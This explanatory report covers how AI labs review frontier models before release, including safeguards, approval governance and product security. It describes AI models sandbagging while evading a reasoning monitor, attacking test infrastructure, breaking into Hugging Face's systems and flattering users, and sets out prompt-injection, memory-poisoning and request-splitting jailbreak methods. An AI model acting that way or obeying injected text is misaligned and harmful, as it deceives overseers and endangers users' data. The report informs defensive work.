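# How AI labs review the security and privacy of frontier models before release

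## What is reviewed before a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. AI labs, the companies that train these models, check each one before customers can use it. Some people try to make the model misbehave, others look for ways to break into the product built on it, and others examine what happens to personal data. Someone with authority then decides whether to release the model. "Security and privacy review" is a loose name for this whole process, which involves several teams.

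### The parts of a release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. To turn the weights into a product, a lab adds safeguards that limit harmful use. These include refusals trained into the model, account checks, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. An application such as ChatGPT adds the log-in page, stored conversations and billing. Many applications also connect to other companies' services through software called connectors, which let a model read from or act in places such as a user's email or a company database.

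Reviewers have to look at a model and its safeguards together, because the same weights can end up in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered under two names. The general public gets Fable, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations get Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed. Testing Mythos shows what the model can do, but reviewers also need to test Fable to see what an ordinary customer can get out of it.

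How a model is monitored can also depend on the interface people use to access it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model has gone beyond the user's instructions, and that can pause the conversation. OpenAI does not run this monitor on one of its interfaces for software developers. On another, certain requests can trigger an alert but not an automatic pause.

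### Four separate questions

**Can outsiders attack the product or its users?** AI products face the same attacks as any web company, such as stolen passwords, but they are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads and the model follows them. For example, when a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message could tell it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the attacker wouldn't need the user's password. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks of this general type on Astra. OpenAI estimates that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, averaged across scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan used a curated set of attacks, so 8.5% is not the risk in everyday use, though it is still far from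 zero for a product that can read someone's email.

Reviewers check whether users can misuse the model, including by jailbreaking it, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists common methods such as rewording a forbidden request, breaking it into steps, or placing it in a different context. If the model refuses to write malware, for example, a user might ask for the same code in six harmless-looking pieces.

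Labs decide which misuse matters most by writing threat models, which describe who might attack a system, how and why. One OpenAI threat model concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that this person would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to discourage the person over time. These safeguards would protect much less if one answer could supply the missing step.

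**Labs review whether someone could steal the model's weights.** A thief who copies them gets the model without the account checks, classifiers or monitoring. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo them. Theft therefore bypasses nearly everything a lab has done to prevent misuse. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) also warns that a model might leak before its developer has applied important safeguards.

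Reviewers check whether the lab handles personal data properly, including training data, user conversations, data from connectors, and what the model might reveal about people. OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it filters out websites that mainly aggregate personal information and trains models to reject requests for private details, even when those details are on the public web. European law requires a data protection impact assessment, a documented analysis of the risks to people's data, before high-risk processing.

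A good answer to one of these questions can make another harder to answer. Stored conversations help a lab spot misuse that its live filters missed, but they also contain sensitive material that users may not want anyone to keep. Even release testing uses such data. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations between users and an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. This test is probably more realistic than one using invented prompts, but it is also another use of data that privacy reviewers have to examine.

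### From checkpoint to monitoring

The sequence below comes mainly from documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have published about themselves. In practice the steps overlap.

OpenAI describes an initial risk assessment, made before development, that identifies hazards and sets safety objectives. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at particular points in training and which it calls snapshots. It also tests a "helpful-only" version that lacks safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores badly on it, and a tester could mistake the refusal for ignorance.

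Capability tests then measure what the model could do for a determined attacker. Labs publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Under most of these frameworks, a model that crosses a set threshold needs stronger protection. OpenAI records capability test results in scorecards. It concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

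That result changed the next stage, the building of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. These include a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one that reads the flagged exchanges and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model stays within what people have authorised, before its own employees could use it. This stage produces an internal Safeguards Report. The public gets a summary because the full version contains details that would help attackers.

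Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or product fail, to find its weaknesses before attackers do. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked an attempt. OpenAI asked them to submit every step of each attack so that its staff could reproduce and fix the problem. The review produces a file of these attacks and a record of which ones OpenAI has fixed. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits. The company says it put mitigations in place.

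The next step is approval. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. "Who decides whether a model can be released" examines this arrangement.

Labs often give an approved model to a few customers first. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got Astra at launch, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Testing can continue during the limited release. In a separate system card for the preview of GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI said it was still testing the safeguards.

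A system card is the main public document of a model release, in which the lab describes the model's tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic supplements its system cards with periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together and describe its mitigations in more detail.

After general release, the lab monitors for misuse, suspends accounts and fixes the problems it finds. It may also revise the model's card. OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in the first month, once to correct health-test scores affected by a misconfiguration. The third revision added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots were a new product built on the existing model, with new ways to act on a user's behalf. In 2023, the UK government suggested that developers could repeat a risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins.

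### Why a model is harder to sign off than a program

Much of the product is ordinary software, and labs test it with standard methods. The security firm SpecterOps, for example, simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems.

The model is harder to check than ordinary software such as a payment page, where a programmer can specify what should happen with an expired card and then test for it. Nobody can write down the right response to every message a person might send to a chatbot, so testers have to sample, and a sample can reveal faults but can't prove that no others exist. Labs are fairly open about this. OpenAI, for example, calls its capability results a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more, and it expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests.

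Late changes to a model can also undermine earlier tests. Further training adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so improving one behaviour can shift another that testers have already checked. In a well-organised program, by contrast, a programmer who changes one function can usually work out which other parts depend on it. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rather than its words, may need new work too, because they depend on patterns that differ from model to model. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model.

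OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, prompted a dispute over how much retesting a late change requires. OpenAI's *Scope of testing* for o1 lists results from both a near-final checkpoint and the released one. It argues that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had brought only incremental gains in formatting and following instructions. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that most of the testing in the card was not done on the model people were getting, and that some of the scores looked too low to be believed even for the earlier version. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, but a model that follows instructions better may also do better on a long, fiddly test of dangerous skills, and rerunning the test is the sure way to find out.

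Labs still run some tests on earlier snapshots of a model, though they now explain this more clearly. Anthropic ran most of its 2026 tests on the final snapshots, but its biology and chemistry red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only one, with good reason, because refusals would have hidden the model's knowledge. Anthropic describes that snapshot as representative, but readers have to trust the company on this.

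### How the practice grew, and what the public can see of it

Labs withheld models well before they had formal frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The caution made sense for a downloadable model, because a lab cannot recall weights once it has published them.

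OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, as a free research preview, changed the problem of reviewing security and privacy. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, so it could adjust the safeguards after launch. It also began collecting conversations from a very large number of people, which meant handling personal data every day.

In July 2023, leading AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments negotiated with the White House. According to the UK government's summary, these included red teaming, protecting model weights, and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. The first safety frameworks followed that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies provide for deployment safeguards, and eleven provide for the security of model weights. The dangers they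 name most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None of the threat models METR lists for these companies covers the handling of users' personal data.

System cards also devote little space to privacy and security controls. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long and has chapters on cyber capabilities and model welfare, but none on privacy. OpenAI's Astra card has two paragraphs on the controls that protect customer data, weights and infrastructure. The labs may have done more work than they published, and they have an obvious reason to keep some security details secret. That reason is weaker for privacy, because a lab could often describe what it checked without helping an attacker.

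A lab may also release a model without a card. TechCrunch (2025) reported that OpenAI was doing this with GPT-4.1, and quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called transparency commitments "ultimately voluntary". California has since required large developers to publish a framework, but the required framework is again about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's 2025 transparency report is one of the fuller accounts a lab has given of its ordinary security and privacy work, but it describes general practice rather than what reviewers found in a particular product. Outsiders learn about findings mostly from regulators, such as the Canadian authorities that investigated ChatGPT, and from incident reports and lawsuits. In March 2023, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that a bug in an open-source library had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, which testing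 the model would not have caught. Almost all of this evidence comes from cases where something went wrong or someone complained, so outsiders can learn little from it about how often reviews find problems in time.

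## Who decides whether a model can be released

Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar procedures for approving frontier models. Specialists write up the test results and the safeguards, a safety official or committee judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive decides, alone or with one colleague. Board members are usually told about the decision, but they can intervene. Both procedures cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but neither specifies who can stop a launch over a privacy problem or an ordinary security bug.

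### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July 2026. It relies mainly on Risk Reports, periodic documents covering Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. In-house experts draft each report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders to comment.

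The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

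The board and the Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because a lab in a hurry can nearly always find a competitor that is doing something worse.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so it makes many release decisions between reports. It still publishes a system card for each model. If a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks. Anthropic itself judges whether the model is that much more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the release, and the policy does not include a separate board vote.

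If Anthropic concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before the public learns about these risks.

Earlier versions of the policy gave the executives less discretion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since version 3.0, dated February 2026, the company has mostly relied on a written argument in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

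According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report in August 2026 that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Under the first policy, a reader could have checked that conclusion against a list of required controls. Now the reader has to judge whether the report's reasoning is sound. That reasoning is more informative than a list of controls but much harder to enforce.

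### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High capability level if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical level if it opens a new route. The framework defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

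Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads it and judges whether the model has reached either level. The group can ask for more evidence, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has reached a level, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk.

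The group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to release a model, and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster."

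The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership and can demand reports and review decisions, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request such delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

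OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds another board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, to oversee these risks for EU purposes. It also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Its definition of harm is broader and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

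### What a "Critical" rating led to

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any when it published the framework in April 2025. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

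On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI began the pause after a separate incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its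 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The company made a real sacrifice by stopping a good deal of work, but it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, so it did not halt development in the plain sense. The new controls could count as the missing standard, allowing work to resume wherever OpenAI had put them in place, although the 1 September announcement listed measures taken for Astra without setting out a general standard to check them against. In effect, OpenAI worked out what "Critical" required while preparing to launch the model that had to meet it.

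The newer Frontier Governance Framework may be a better guide to what OpenAI actually did. It describes the same level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but it does not require an automatic halt. OpenAI can keep developing a model, and can release it, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI had evidence that supported releasing Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also set traps around very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol attacked the traps in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

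There was also evidence against releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly.

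This matters for approval because the Safety Advisory Group relies on capability tests. OpenAI answered that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes the alignment tests are trustworthy.

OpenAI describes the approval itself only briefly, saying that the internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The description does not show whether anyone in the group had doubts or whether the board's committee looked at the decision.

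GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is also rated Critical for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December that its own results supported the rating for both models. So far, a Critical rating has led to delays and extra safeguards, but it has not prevented a model's public release.

### Four other companies

The table below draws on the February 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, and on the August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, and later versions may name different bodies.

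| Company | Evidence | Who approves | When release has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A safety case, meaning a written argument that the safeguards are adequate | Internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council | Until the responsible body finds the safety case adequate |
| Microsoft | Capability assessments before and after safeguards, with a recommendation | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | If safeguards cannot bring the risk down to low or medium |
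| Meta | Threat models, test results and an assessment of the remaining risk | Senior leadership | If the risk is still high; if it is critical, development stops too |
| xAI | Benchmark results, with a "risk owner" responsible for each area | The framework names no final approver | If the model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted requests, among other criteria |

Of the four, only Google DeepMind gives the decision to named committees, but their members are company insiders, so they may differ less from Microsoft's executive officers than they seem to. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is the easiest rule to check, but it is also easy to pass if the test questions are weak. Because xAI names no approver, it is unclear who would be accountable if that happened.

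### One decision, step by step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is a rare case of a lab describing how it made a release decision that it regrets. The problem was the model's behaviour, not its security or its handling of personal data, but the account shows how evidence and doubts reach the people who decide.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

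Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions to measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness. It also ran safety tests, which focused mostly on serious harms and malicious users. Internal experts spent time talking to the model, which staff informally called a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version.

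OpenAI's offline results for the update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style. Nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against the testers' vague concerns. It decided to release the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

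Users' approval was a particularly poor basis for deciding whether to release the update. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and believes this weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. The A/B test then measured whether people liked the updated model. A flattering model would do well on both the ratings and the test, so the test was unlikely to catch the problem that the training had caused.

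A failed safety test could block a launch, but a tester who thought something was off could only report it and hope that someone took it seriously. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.

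The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped, because it applies to releases that could plausibly reach a new capability level, and a change of personality doesn't do that. When OpenAI revised the framework ten days before the rollout, it also took persuasion off the list of risks and left it to other policies.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

An approval procedure is of little use if someone can bypass it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new models before release. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported a secondhand allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4.

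Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. OpenAI gave the newspaper a general reply that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

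The evidence is press reporting, but Microsoft's correction confirms the main point. The journalist Keach Hagey also reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which executives had not mentioned it. If this is right, the test went ahead without review by either board, because Microsoft did not wait for the joint board and OpenAI's directors did not know about the test.

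Technical controls can help with the first problem. Encrypting a model's files and withholding the key until the reviewers have signed off makes it harder for an impatient team to skip the review. OpenAI tightened access to Astra's checkpoints in a similar way, though mainly to guard against theft and misuse. The second problem is harder, because directors nearly always depend on executives to tell them what is going on.

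### How independent the reviewers are

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the executives who want to launch the model. They choose its members, can decline to reappoint them after a year, and can ignore their advice. The group still has some influence because OpenAI records its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so colleagues may find out if an executive overrules the group. That probably discourages careless decisions, but it would not stop a chief executive who was determined to release a model.

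Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger formal position, since the policy requires this officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, and it gives the officer no special protection against dismissal. In October 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the job from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder can probably resist a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can, but co-founders also own part of the company and would gain from a successful launch.

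There is a good case for having insiders do this work. They understand the model, can see the raw results and can get faults fixed quickly. An outsider with a veto but little information might approve every model, or block releases more or less at random. Insiders can also be candid about their own failures. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

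Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. This may well be true, but a company that sets its own deadlines might also be expected to relax one after it was missed, and outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

Other employees provide a further check. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. This review does not cover whether its decisions were right, so a company could approve a dangerous model and still pass if it followed its procedures.

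Directors and trustees are less directly involved in a launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the Safety and Security Committee when the company formed it in May 2024, but he left that September, which removed a conflict of interest. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The external auditors that a White House accord called for in September 2026 may also help.

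Timing limits what these bodies can do. Anthropic's directors and trustees normally receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it, and by then some of the models it covers are already public. They would have more influence if they saw the evidence before a major launch, when a delay would be less disruptive. It would also help if companies had to disclose when executives overrule a recommendation to wait, which neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires.

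## How the product's own security is checked

AI labs publish little about how they check the ordinary software around a model. Microsoft has published a fuller account of its Security Development Lifecycle, a process that all of its development teams must follow. The account describes Microsoft's own rules, so it is a good guide to what a thorough review contains, but it is not evidence of how carefully any one team carried it out.

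### The conventional review

The review begins before anyone has written much code. The team lists what an attacker might want, including intangible things such as users' privacy. It then draws a data flow diagram, which Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends as a minimum. For a chatbot, the diagram would show a message going from the user's browser to the company's servers, then to the model and back, with copies sent to the conversation store and the logs. These copies are easy to forget, and a conversation the user has deleted may remain in one of them. The team also marks trust boundaries, the points where data crosses between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust.

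The team builds the threat model from the diagram by working out what an attacker could do at each point and rating the threats by risk. It then adds protections against the serious threats to the product's requirements. Microsoft checks every threat model for accuracy and completeness before release and requires teams to update it whenever the product changes.

Someone other than the author has to review the code, which makes it harder for one person to introduce a mistake or sabotage the product. Automated tools scan the code for common flaws and for passwords left in it. Fuzz testing feeds the program malformed data to see whether it fails safely. Another tool lists the open-source components the product depends on and checks them for known vulnerabilities.

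Testers also check the separation between accounts by setting up two and trying to use one to read the other's conversations, files or billing details. In a penetration test, authorised testers then attack the running system, where they can find flaws that appear only when components work together. Microsoft regularly uses its own staff and outside companies for this. A penetration test covers the system as it was when tested, so a large change afterwards can make the result out of date.

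Teams rate security flaws on a scale agreed in advance and fix the worst first. In Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server can drop from "Critical" to "Important" if the attack needs a user to do something, such as open a file. But an AI assistant that opens files by itself can take that step without the attacker having to trick a person, so reviewers may need to rate such flaws more severely.

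A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, usually comes last, so that the company doesn't pay for flaws a scanner would have caught. Labs also use the term for paid contests to jailbreak a model. Anthropic, for example, ran bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers in 2026. These contests test a safeguard, so even a very good one may not reveal flaws in other parts of the product, such as the log-in page.

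### The March 2023 ChatGPT data exposure

An early ChatGPT failure shows why the conventional review still matters. ChatGPT kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that it didn't have to search its main database for every request. Its servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. A server took a connection from the pool, sent a request, collected the answer and put the connection back.

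OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, the open-source library that managed these connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer could stay in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. This usually produced an error. But if the leftover answer was the type of data the new request expected, ChatGPT treated it as valid, even when it belonged to someone else.

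On 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. This included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

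OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch, and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who asked for it.

No evaluation of the model would have found this fault, because the model was working properly. A scan of the product's dependencies would probably have missed it too, since scanners look for flaws that someone has already reported. Testing account separation under heavy load, with many cancelled requests, would have been more likely to find it. The check OpenAI added is better still, because it can stop data from reaching the wrong person even if the next fault has a different cause.

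### What AI adds

Google has its own method for reviewing AI products, the Secure AI Framework, which divides a system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and matches 15 risks to controls. A conventional review already covers much of the infrastructure and the application. The model is harder to cover because it receives commands and untrusted content in the same stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Microsoft (2026), describing how it has extended its lifecycle to AI, says that AI systems "collapse" the trust boundaries of ordinary software. Reviewers therefore need to put the trust boundary in the code around the model, where a programmer can enforce it.

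The model's answers also need to be treated as untrusted. Google's *Focus on Agents* points out that an application usually turns an answer into formatted text, links and images. If the application doesn't sanitize the answer first, an attacker who has manipulated the model could use the answer to leak data or run malicious code in the user's browser.

Many assistants also write and run programs. Labs run these in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Reviewers need to know what the sandbox can reach, such as the internet, passwords or other users' files. Agents that work for hours or days also raise the question of how long a permission should last. A user who lets an agent send one email on Monday may not expect it to send more on Friday. Google recommends giving an agent only the tools and access its task requires, having it ask the user before it changes anything, and logging what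 it does. Microsoft's review now includes methods for shutting agents down.

AI also writes much of the code under review. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. Someone other than the author is supposed to review code, but if one copy of a model checks what another copy wrote, both may miss the same mistake. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before merging them, but gives no figures for how many flaws the review catches or misses.

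The amount of work to check is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them. In April 2026 the company froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. Review of product code could easily run into the same problem, because AI can increase the amount of code much faster than a company can hire people able to judge it.

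To help deal with its wider security backlog, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

### A worked example: giving a chatbot a memory

Suppose a lab wants its chatbot to remember facts between conversations, such as that a user is vegetarian or manages a sales team. This adds one data store to the data flow diagram, which the model writes to in one conversation and reads from in later ones.

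Adding memory changes the threat model much more than it changes the diagram. Without memory, an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt. With it, an attack can unfold over days, as in a hypothetical example from Microsoft (2026). A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the hidden instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text as a memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. By then the user has probably forgotten the document, and investigators will struggle to connect the two events.

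The table shows how a team might review the feature. The controls and several of the tests come from Microsoft's guidance on memory. That guidance gives no criteria for passing, so the release conditions in the table are illustrative.

| What could go wrong | Control | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document plants a malicious memory | Save only what the user meant to save, and record its source | Hide instructions in documents, including instructions split across conversations | Success rate below a limit set in advance, and no action without the user's approval |
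| One user's memories reach another user | Separate accounts with access controls in ordinary code | Request memories from the wrong account, including under heavy load | No leaks |
| The chatbot stores something too sensitive | Block passwords, payment data and government ID numbers; never infer health, religion or politics | Supply such details openly and by implication | No blocked item in the store |
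| An old memory distorts a new answer | Check each memory for relevance, age and tampering before using it | Plant outdated and irrelevant memories | No memory overrides a safety rule |
| A user cannot get rid of a memory | Let users view, edit and delete memories | Delete a memory, then search every copy | The memory is gone by the promised deadline |

The lab can reasonably require that no data leak between accounts, because ordinary code controls who can read what. Testers can try only a sample of the attacks that plant memories, so the lab can't require that none succeed. The first row therefore also requires the user's approval, which limits the damage when a planted memory gets through.

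After testing, the team sorts the remaining flaws by severity. It should delay the launch for any leak of data between accounts, however rare. It could probably launch with a bug that makes the chatbot recommend steak to someone who has recently become vegetarian, as long as someone is assigned to fix it.

Microsoft also recommends logging every time the system creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, so that investigators can trace an attack and undo it. Like stored conversations, these logs conflict with privacy, and Microsoft acknowledges that companies have to balance logging against collecting less data.

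Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies or individuals were increasingly poisoning AI assistants' memories for promotion, and warned that "Summarize with AI" buttons could secretly influence what an assistant recommends.

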